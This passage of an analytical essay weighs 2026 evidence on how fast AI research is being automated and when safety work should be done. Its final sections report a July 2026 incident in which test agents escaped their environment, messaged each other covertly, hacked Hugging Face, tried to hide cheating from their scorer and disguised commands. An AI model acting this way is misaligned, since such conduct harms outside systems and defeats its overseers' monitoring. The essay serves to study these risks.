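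Tadepalli also offers another cause for part of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute but not experimental compute, the computing power on which researchers test their ideas. A company whose researchers have become more productive has every reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, sets out Greenblatt's formula:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

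Doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes software improve about 1.37 times as fast. If software supplies two thirds of all progress, overall progress is 1.24 times as fast, which matches the figure in Tadepalli's first essay. He concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the calculation includes the extra compute. Half of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is a speed-up of 1.4 instead of 1.7.

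His two objections don't fully account for a doubling in the pace of progress. In the same formula, twice the normal experimental compute and a 1.3-fold labour speed-up together make progress about 1.4 times as fast, which equals METR's estimate when other companies' models are included. With a labour speed-up that small, Anthropic would need five to six times its normal experimental compute to double its pace, and more if ideas are getting harder to find. Either Anthropic expanded its experiments enormously, or AI helps more than OpenAI's survey implies, or METR's central estimate is too high.

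Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute, and gives a first snapshot. A series of such figures would show whether experimental compute had outgrown its trend. This matters for forecasts because a company can expand its experiments only as fast as it can buy or reassign chips, whereas better AI can help make still better AI.

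Google DeepMind's recovery gives Tadepalli one more reason for doubt. Its public models had been far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI six months earlier, but had roughly caught up by November. Yet its results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. If AI assistance were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli accepts that a gap between the companies' unreleased models probably remains.

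### Whether progress will stay fast

The philosopher David Thorstad made a more general case against runaway progress in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, before any of this evidence existed. The hypothesis is that AI able to improve itself would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it far exceeded human level. One of his objections is that research has diminishing returns, because researchers find the easy ideas first and each further advance takes more work. Another is that bottlenecks limit progress, because a process with several necessary steps can't go much faster than the step that is hardest to speed up.

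Cotra's calculation already includes diminishing returns. The human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. She thinks AI may well do so, and each improvement would then speed up the next. A naive extrapolation of this gives superintelligence within a year. Thorstad's argument is a reason to doubt that extrapolation, but not to doubt that the recent doubling was real.

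METR looked for the obstacles Thorstad describes and saw no strong diminishing returns, and no shortage of compute or data that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the view that such limits have already taken hold, but it is weak evidence about the longer run because it covers only one company and about a year ahead, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

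The forecast of an SAR doesn't depend on runaway growth. The research-taste method assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, and it still gives 2027. To push that date back, diminishing returns would have to slow progress within months. Thorstad's objections are stronger against the later stage, when AI is predicted to go from matching the best researchers to far exceeding everyone.

A model by the computational scientist Hendrik Luuk shows how a bottleneck would limit even a perfect researcher. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, assumes that intelligence helps an agent choose which idea to test but doesn't make the test any shorter. An agent of intelligence β picks the best idea with probability β and otherwise guesses at random. If a fraction *r* of the available ideas are good, its chance of picking a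 good one is

β + (1 − β)*r*

However hard the problem is, an agent with β = 1 succeeds at most ten times as often as one with β = 0.1. Its advantage is that large when good ideas are very rare and smaller when they are common. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect agent needed about 9 units of time to finish in a digital setting but 902 in a physical one, where each test took 100 times as long.

The ceiling of ten comes from the values Luuk chose for β, so it doesn't predict how much faster AI could make real research. The contrast between the two settings is more useful. AI research happens on computers, where many experiments are quick, though the largest training runs are not. Tests in medicine, engineering and manufacturing are much slower. Bottlenecks should therefore delay an SAR less than they delay the new technologies that people expect from superintelligence.

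### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR studied how fast AI is automating AI research, so its report contains no evidence about how soon an SAR would lead to TED-AI. People with long timelines often doubt that this step would be quick. They expect progress to stall for lack of data from fields outside AI research, or because success in many jobs is hard to measure. They could accept every number in the report and still not expect superintelligence soon. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible, but he says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

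In the AI Futures Model, TED-AI is one more milestone of AI research, which an SAR would reach by doing that research faster. Dwarkesh Patel defends a similar view. For a year and a half he had argued that AI systems were less useful than they seemed because they lacked basic abilities to learn, but in November 2026 he said that he expected superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. It is still better than GPT-3 at almost everything. He expects AI that is good at AI research to produce, in a single year, as much progress as separates those two models.

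Patel argues that AI researchers can measure general progress, and that methods they develop for one task tend to work on others. For example, they can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and later found that it was also good at generating text and images. The techniques behind reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple coding problems.

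Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that choosing a measure nobody can game is most of the work, and that it takes new data. Patel answered with a study he had done with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared text collections and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers had learned to filter it and to generate synthetic text. This required no expertise in other fields, so an SAR could presumably do it too.

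The study is convincing for abilities that AI can learn from text, but less so for jobs in which people learn from slow or private experience, such as running a clinical trial or managing a factory. METR's own caveat about messy tasks supports this doubt. The 2026 evidence supports this step less than any other in the TED-AI forecast.

Safety work may still have an early deadline. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviews the head of the Alignment Research Center, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board. Christiano thinks an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still become so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If so, an AI could be dangerous while still worse than people at many ordinary jobs, and a delay between the SAR and TED-AI would give less protection than it seems to.

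### If nobody slows down

All the forecasts for 2027 describe what will happen if companies and governments let development continue at full speed. Lifland and colleagues, who want a pause, state this condition. If developers slowed down and 2027 passed without an SAR, their forecast would not have been wrong.

Christiano's forecast also assumes the current trajectory continues, in which case he sees a 1 in 3 chance that, within a year, there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

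The table sets these views beside others from the same month.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
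| Patel | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |

Tadepalli thinks superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely, but he gives no probability. Christiano's forecast is compatible with that, since he gives superintelligence a 1 in 3 chance of arriving within a year. Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, though he thinks giving it a negligible chance is clearly a mistake. He wants plans that would work whether the crucial events came in 2027 or later.

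In a conversation Patel published on 27 November, after Tadepalli's essay appeared, Kokotajlo still expected superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, five years earlier than the date Ord had quoted for him. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, predictions that can be checked a year from now.

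The November update answers some of Tadepalli's points in advance. It warns that staff reports might be too high, and the one method in its table that extrapolates those reports directly gives the latest date, mid-2028. It also says modelling errors are very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions. But the 1.7 comes from METR's estimate of AI's share, which is where extra experimental compute would make a difference.

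If Tadepalli is right about that share, the main reason for revising the forecasts in November is much weaker, and a reader might go back to the ones from August. Kokotajlo's August forecast already gave even odds of an SAR before 2029. Tadepalli's essay is mainly about how fast AI is improving and how far it will go. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes both questions from the direction AI is heading. Someone who accepts Tadepalli's whole argument has a good reason to doubt superintelligence in 2027, but needs other arguments to conclude that it is decades away.

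## How long safety work takes and when it is best done

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has an analogy for people who think a distant danger can wait. If astronomers picked up radio signals from space, found a spaceship with their telescopes and worked out that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about the landing straight away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who retold the analogy in 2017, added that anyone who would rather do nothing yet ought to have a schedule of what needs doing and how long before the landing each task should start. Yudkowsky thinks that people without such a schedule are only procrastinating.

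The analogy is a good argument for thinking about the problem early, but it helps less in deciding what to do first. In the analogy, everyone can see the ship and knows when it will arrive, whereas forecasts for advanced AI range over decades. A government with thirty years' notice might sensibly train linguists and build better telescopes before designing defences against a species it had never seen. In his 2014 essay, Ord works out when that order makes sense for risks to humanity's survival.

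### Ord's case for building capacity first

Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how best to tackle it. He imagines a researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that another risk was more serious, that a different part of the AI problem was the critical one, that mainstream AI researchers would have done her work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. The research might also have been easier later, with better tools. Because of these possibilities, he estimates that early research might be worth less than a tenth as much as later research.

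Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. One is course setting, which means finding out whether a movement is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it if so. If a group is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, every year of delay produces more specialists it doesn't need. Another is self-improvement, such as taking a degree or making an organisation less likely to collapse. These improvements help in every remaining year, provided they last without much upkeep.

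Work to increase the resources available for safety is also best started early. Ord calculates that money invested at a few percent a year would buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can add far more, and he thinks an hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. But he warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

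His last reason for starting early is that some stages of the work have to follow one another, so adding staff at the end can't make up for lost time.

Ord concludes that people should build general capacity first and do most of the specific research later. Money, political influence and committed supporters stay useful because people can direct them at whatever turns out to matter. He makes exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, gives the field academic standing or keeps supporters interested, but justifies each by its effect on later work.

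This advice depended on Ord's estimate that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He based the estimate on a survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers.

### The same reasoning with one to five years left

The shorter forecasts of November 2026 leave about one to five years for safety work. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

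Ord gives no formula, but his figures allow a rough calculation. It assumes that specific research loses value at a constant yearly rate the earlier it is done, so that research done 25 years before the end is worth a tenth as much as research done at the end. It also assumes that a movement grows by 20% a year and that savings earn 3% a year after inflation. The table gives all values in hours of specific research done at the very end.

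| Years until advanced AI | An hour of specific research now | An hour of recruiting now | An hour's pay invested now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 95 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.2 | 1.03 |

With 25 years left, an hour of recruiting achieves about 950 times as much as an hour of research. With five years left it achieves four times as much, and with one year 1.3 times. Even the one-year figure is too high, because it is calculated as if recruits were useful at once. If they need six months of training, they miss half the year.

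The 12-year row matches Ord's current median of 2038 for transformative AI, which is almost the same date he used in 2014 for a slightly different milestone. Someone whose timeline has not changed since then should still have shifted a good deal of effort from recruiting to research, because twelve years have passed.

Nearsightedness has probably decreased faster than the table assumes. In 2014 nobody knew what kind of system would become the most capable. Researchers can now run experiments on language models, and the systems that arrive in a year or two will probably resemble them. The longer the wait, the more likely another design will replace these models and make part of the work useless.

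Long training is hard to justify when little time remains. In tlevin's example, a two-year degree breaks even if seven years remain, so it would be a loss if only five did. Course setting is easier to justify because it can be quick. A team that takes a week to check whether its two-year project is the right one spends 1% of its time, and it may not have time to recover from a wrong choice.

Serial depth, the time a project needs because some steps must follow others, matters much more when timelines are short. The business examples Ord knew of involved a couple of years at most, which is a small part of 25 to 35 years, so this factor hardly affected his conclusion in 2014. But two years is 40% of a five-year timeline and twice a one-year timeline. On the shortest forecasts, some projects could not be finished in time, however many people worked on them.

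Ord expected the best career advice to change over the coming decades, from building a movement, to gathering flexible resources, to specialist technical work. If advanced AI is less than five years away, his reasoning implies that it is already time for the specialist work he advised most people to postpone.

### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson has made the fullest argument against an early start. In September 2019 he told AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, that "probably now isn't the right time" for a lot of effort, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He returned to the subject in a 2022 essay, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* His argument has four premises:

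1. People will know more about the problem later.
2. Money saved now will pay for more work later.
3. Problems will show themselves before it is too late to fix them.
4. Progress comes in many small steps, so no sudden leap will overtake those who wait.

In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away. He gave the example of people in the year 1000 trying to build up a field to study nuclear war. Hanson said that a field should come into being just before anyone needs it, so the time it takes to build should roughly match the time left. By that rule, a field that takes ten years to build can wait if AI is a century away, but is already late if AI is five years away.

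Hanson based his timeline on the judgment of experienced AI researchers, who had seen many hard problems. He said almost all of them denied that human-level AI was close. He gave less weight to their forecasts of 40 or 50 years, because the dates changed with the wording of the question. Wording also changed the dates in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but their 50% date for all occupations being fully automatable was 2116. This is a reason to distrust both dates, not to prefer the later one. Over the 18 months that Todd checked, AI progressed faster than experts had expected.

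A short timeline also makes the second premise much weaker. Savings that earn 3% a year grow by only 16% in five years. A donor whose investments double every year has a better reason to wait, as long as money can still buy the work when the wait is over.

The first premise remains true, but it now supports a different conclusion. Hanson thinks people can anticipate failures only when they have a concrete design in front of them. Engineers who check a nuclear plant go through every pipe that might burst, which they couldn't do with only an abstract description of the plant. He therefore approved of work on problems that already existed in 2019, such as hackers and deepfakes. Today's most capable models are also concrete systems whose failures people can study. His premise still counts against detailed plans for systems that nobody can yet describe.

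The third premise still stands, because the date when AI arrives doesn't determine whether small failures will come before large ones. Hanson compares AI to cars, which have frequent small crashes that teach people how to prevent more. His 2022 essay describes an AI that schedules journeys for a taxi firm. If it stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. He accepts that an AI in charge of an army could do much more damage before anyone cut off its supplies, but he thinks people already know how to guard against coups. Whether AI failures will give such clear warnings early enough is a separate dispute.

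The fourth premise also still holds, but it is less reassuring than it was in 2019. Hanson asks how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in big jumps. If human-level AI would arrive in a single leap after an average wait of two centuries, it would have a 0.5% chance of arriving each year, including next year, and he agrees that this would be worth preparing for. If it needs thousands of small advances instead, the wait will be within perhaps 10% of two centuries, and nobody has to prepare yet. He thinks the history of innovation fits the second case. For example, the speed of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly, and a few famous papers account for only a small share of all academic citations.

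Small steps give people time only if they come slowly. Suppose a problem becomes visible ten steps before it is dangerous. At two steps a year, people have five years to deal with it, and at ten steps a year they have one. At the faster pace, a five-year project would finish too late even though no single step was large. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, a company can pass through the same small advances in half the time.

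Hanson thought between 10 and 100 people should always be thinking about the problem, partly so that somebody could tell when more were needed. He suggested that it might already be time to set up a tracking system, in which experts would judge how close AI was to solving each remaining difficulty. This would partly meet Yudkowsky's demand for a schedule.

He also saw a drawback in raising the alarm too early. Enthusiasts for space colonisation have said for fifty years that its time has come, and he thought people might not believe them when they were finally right. This objection will lose its force if the forecasts for 2027 are correct, but it will look much stronger if they are wrong by decades.

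### Work that extra people cannot speed up

Hanson's second premise depends on later money being able to buy the same work. Ord's point about serial depth is a reason to doubt this. He cites *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's book about why adding programmers often fails to rescue a late software project.

A hypothetical project might have two years of stages that must be done in order and eight years of other work that can be divided among teams. One team would finish in ten years, and four teams would finish in four. More money could pay for more teams, but it couldn't bring the total below two years.

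Even work that people can share costs much more when it is rushed. Under the square-root rule behind Tadepalli's figures, a project that would take one team five years needs 25 teams to finish in one, and total wages are five times as high. A funder who waited four years while savings grew at 3% a year would have about 13% more money to pay those wages.

Public institutions have stages of this kind. A licensing agency needs a law before it can hire inspectors, and the inspectors need to learn the job before they can catch violations. By contrast, a team that tests models for dangerous behaviour can begin with the next model and divide the tests among many people. The reply to Hanson is therefore strong for some kinds of safety work and weak for others. The evidence for it is also thin, since Ord had only business examples and did not know how many years ahead research on a new risk needs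 to begin.

### What AI researchers say about working on it today

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They showed some of them Russell's summary of the alignment problem, in which a machine gives people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. They then asked how valuable it was to work on this problem today, compared with other problems in AI. AI Impacts gives the 1,321 answers:

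| Value of working on it today | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much more valuable | 9% |
| More valuable | 22% |
| As valuable | 39% |
| Less valuable | 22% |
| Much less valuable | 8% |

Nearly equal shares of the researchers rated the work more valuable (31%) and less valuable (30%). The share rating it more valuable was about 9% in the 2016 survey and 27% in 2022.

In the same survey, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, so respondents' reluctance did not come from thinking it trivial or easy. Their timelines offer one possible explanation. They gave even odds of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, 24 years away. Ord had advised leaving most specific research until later when AI was about that far off, so someone who agreed with him completely could have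 answered "less valuable". However, the survey did not ask for reasons, and some respondents may have thought that nobody knew how to make progress.

On a broader question, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had at the time, and only 8% wanted less. The survey defined this research to include work on bias and policy as well as long-term risks. Respondents were also comparing its priority with the existing level, not with the priority of other research, so the two results are compatible.

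Opinion has probably changed since 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the expectations in its 2024 survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Of the interviewees, those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

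Researchers also seem more supportive of slowing AI down than they were. In the 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain. Wanting to slow AI down is also not the same as having a view on when safety research is most productive.

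### Whether AI shortens the work

AI could make a late start less harmful, because it might do in months what takes people years. Extra staff can only speed up a project to a limited extent when its stages must follow one another, but AI could shorten it further by making each stage faster.

The best recent measurements concern the pace of AI development in general. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets it if its models improve at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already met it.

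For safety, what matters is whether AI speeds up protective work as much as it speeds up the arrival of the danger. Suppose a project takes *L* years at the old pace and advanced AI is *T* years away at the old pace. If AI makes the safety work *b* times as fast and AI development *a* times as fast, the project is ready in time when

*L* / *b* < *T* / *a*

A four-year safety project that starts now would finish in time if advanced AI were five years away. If AI doubles the speed of both safety work and AI development, the project takes two years and advanced AI arrives after two and a half, so the project still succeeds. If AI development doubles its pace but safety researchers gain only the 1.3-fold speed-up that Tadepalli derived from OpenAI's staff survey, the project takes 3.1 years and finishes too late. It also finishes too late, after 2.75 years, if both speeds double but 18 months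 of the project can't be shortened, such as the time needed to pass a law.

METR's investigation estimates *a* at one company but does not estimate *b*. There are reasons to expect *b* to be smaller. METR cautions that messy work may not have sped up as much, and much safety research is messy. For example, it is hard to grade a claim that a model will behave well in untested situations. In 2023, only a fifth of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey thought it likely that by 2028 users would be able to learn the true reasons for an advanced system's choices.

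People also have to check any research they hand over to AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites Anthropic's *Automated researchers can subtly sandbag* (2025). Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. If an AI can do this on a safety project without anyone noticing, its results need other checks before they are safe to use, and a faster researcher doesn't shorten those checks.

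In 2014, Ord gave the prospect of better tools as one reason to postpone research, and it is still a good reason to postpone some of it. Large sets of routine experiments, for example, may be much cheaper to run next year. There is less reason to postpone writing laws, training inspectors and developing reliable ways to check an AI's research, because AI will speed these up less and people need the checks before they can trust AI with the rest of the work.

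## Whether a clear warning will come in time

People who postpone safety work until the danger is clearer need three things to go right. A sign of the danger has to appear, people have to recognise it, and enough time has to remain for the work. For a project with a lead time of *L*, waiting is safe only if

time from the sign to the danger > time people take to recognise it and start work + *L*

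Hanson expects problems to show themselves first, but that doesn't mean there will be enough time to respond. If a sign came three years before the danger and people spent 18 months arguing about what it meant, only 18 months would remain, too little for a two-year project.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky doubts that people will ever agree that they have seen a clear warning. His 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. According to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, students filled in a questionnaire in a small room while the experimenters let in white smoke through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror.

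Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In five of the eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a student alone, somebody would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

The 10% is a single person, since "only one of the ten subjects" who sat with the actors reported the smoke, according to the original paper as quoted in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*. With so few subjects, the true rate could be as high as about 45%, which is still far below 75%.

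Yudkowsky attributes this to people not wanting to look frightened of something harmless. Each student tries to appear calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same, so everyone concludes there is nothing to worry about. He thinks a fire alarm works by removing this embarrassment. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

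He expects no such moment for AI, because people can always explain an achievement away. The first impressive tasks computers manage are likely to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mainly learned that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence.

Yudkowsky does not expect experts to notice in time that a breakthrough is near, either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks such estimates mostly reflect the feeling of not knowing how to do something, which is much the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before it. People outside the leading project know even less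 about how close a breakthrough is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom thought human-level AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a score of 80% or more on Winograd schemas, which test whether a computer can work out what a word like "it" refers to. The best score was then between 50% and 60%. Within months it rose to about 70%, which made the prediction look much less safe, though it had not failed.

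These stories show that leading experts can be badly wrong shortly before a breakthrough, but not how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose cases in which it did. He accepts that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. Some experts foresaw nuclear weapons. Leo Szilard patented the idea of a chain reaction in 1934, and in August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt, six years before Hiroshima.

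Yudkowsky concludes that people who wait for an agreed signal will still be waiting when advanced AI arrives. He compares them to donors who plan to give next year and a year later are often still planning to give next year. He advises anyone who really intends to work on the problem later to spend a couple of hours on it every six months and publish the best plan they can think of, however bad.

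### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), of AI Impacts, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious but disagrees that they need an alarm before they can act. Real fire alarms often fail to get people moving. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. A fire at a Woolworths store in 1979 killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

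By her account, people usually respond to danger through a slow build-up of evidence and argument. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another gets up to look, and a few speak up early and accept that they may look silly. She gives several examples of people taking precautions without any single moment of agreement:

- **The ozone layer.** A few scientists were already worried when the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976. Bans on the chemicals responsible followed.
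- **Recombinant DNA.** A small number of biologists worried about some early experiments in combining genes from different organisms. Their concern led to the Asilomar conference on safety rules, though other scientists opposed them to the end.
- **Climate change.** Concern has grown for decades, and people still disagree about which event should have settled the matter.

One reader of Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* replied that she had shown only that alarms are rare. The reader argued that most dangers might lack a way to make everyone aware of them together, and that this might be exactly why people handle them badly. Grace partly concedes the point, since she doubts that the ordinary process is obviously good enough for AI.

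Her examples do answer Yudkowsky's claim that people without an alarm will never start, but they are less reassuring about how quickly people act. Chemists proposed in 1974 that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol. That 13-year response was fast enough for ozone but would be far too slow for an AI system that might arrive in five years.

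Grace's most useful observation is that people build fire alarms, deciding in advance how much smoke should set off the bell and what everyone should do when it rings. People can write a cautious rule long before an emergency without looking scared, and others can later follow it without looking scared because the rule requires it. She suggests that AI has no such alarm because nobody has built one.

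### Etzioni's canaries

In 2020, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, named some warning signals in *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*. He called them canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of gas. They were AI that formulates its own learning problems, self-driving cars as good as human drivers, AI doctors, and an AI assistant able to hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. He thought worry about superintelligence was a distraction until these began to appear. After that, he expected "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross.

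The warning sign Etzioni proposed for conversation has clearly appeared. His example of what AI could not yet do was Amazon's Alexa, which could not tell him what to do about a trophy that didn't fit into his carry-on "because it is too large". Chatbots have handled such questions easily since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

The other three are harder to judge. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within limited areas, and Etzioni asked for human-level driving. An AI that could do everything a doctor does would be close to matching experts in general, and forecasters in November 2026 still thought that was in the future. AI has begun to set problems for itself: in July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, organised research projects that nobody had assigned to them. But according to METR's account of Anthropic, AI still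 depended on people for the most important parts of training.

*Response to Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, argues that Etzioni's "canaries", his proposed warning signs, would give very little notice. Several of them require such general ability that human-level AI would soon follow, while preparing for it might take many years. The post compares Etzioni's plan to funding disease control only after a local outbreak has started to spread.

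The conversation canary has given at least four years' notice, which is plenty for some projects but too little for others. Etzioni's article is also a weaker reason to wait today, because a reader who took his advice literally and waited for the first canary would have started work in late 2022.

### The warning of July 2026

The clearest test of these arguments came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

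Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant its agents to work separately, but 1,206 of them had found a way to exchange messages. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they sent more than 70,000 messages and that over 700 agents joined the attack.

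*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could hide their cheating from it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but they already had a way to work those out. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. In about 7% of the records the team examined, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. OpenAI found that its scorer didn't make the check the agents were trying to defeat.

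The attack supports Hanson's view that AI will fail in limited ways before it fails disastrously. The damage was small, and people learned a great deal from it. The attack also fits Grace's picture of slowly accumulating evidence, because it wasn't the first sign. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) and OpenAI's own account describe several earlier ones.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | What people at OpenAI did |
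|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the messages mattered |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to the agents' message board and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal software service, which fails | The security team repaired the service, wiped the message board without knowing what it was, and restarted the tests |
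| 19 July | A security alert flags unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests, and the next day connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

OpenAI therefore took nearly eight weeks after the first observation to respond effectively. It could switch its agents off, as Etzioni had hoped, but did so eight days after they first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

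This resembles the smoke-filled room in that several people saw something odd and the tests continued. But the cause may have been different, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that staff kept quiet for fear of looking foolish. One team had a piece of the evidence, another had to make the decision, and nobody connected the two. Better internal reporting could fix that even if people remained just as afraid of embarrassment.

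### Whether people recognised it

Outside OpenAI, people disagreed about what the attack meant, much as Yudkowsky had predicted. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, called it "an important wake-up call" in an interview for *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated to complete a task people had given it.

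The security researcher Marcus Hutchins thought OpenAI's announcement was mainly publicity, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* Cris Thomas, another security specialist, told Muncaster that the real story was the humans who designed the experiment and kept it running after the warning signs. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* observed that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications.

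Woodward and Hutchins spoke in July, before METR published its findings, so their doubts are weak evidence about how people see the attack now. Thomas's view is also compatible with alarm. If companies keep running dangerous tests after several warnings, that is a reason to worry about the companies as well as the agents.

People acted despite the disagreement. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed the training of new frontier models and announced stricter isolation and monitoring for its tests. In late August it was still holding back its Astra model. It also accepted that it might have to pace its progress to keep safeguards ahead of the risks. Sabin reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

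Governments moved more slowly. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California opened an investigation in September. On 16 November California sued, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public and of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its inquiry, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

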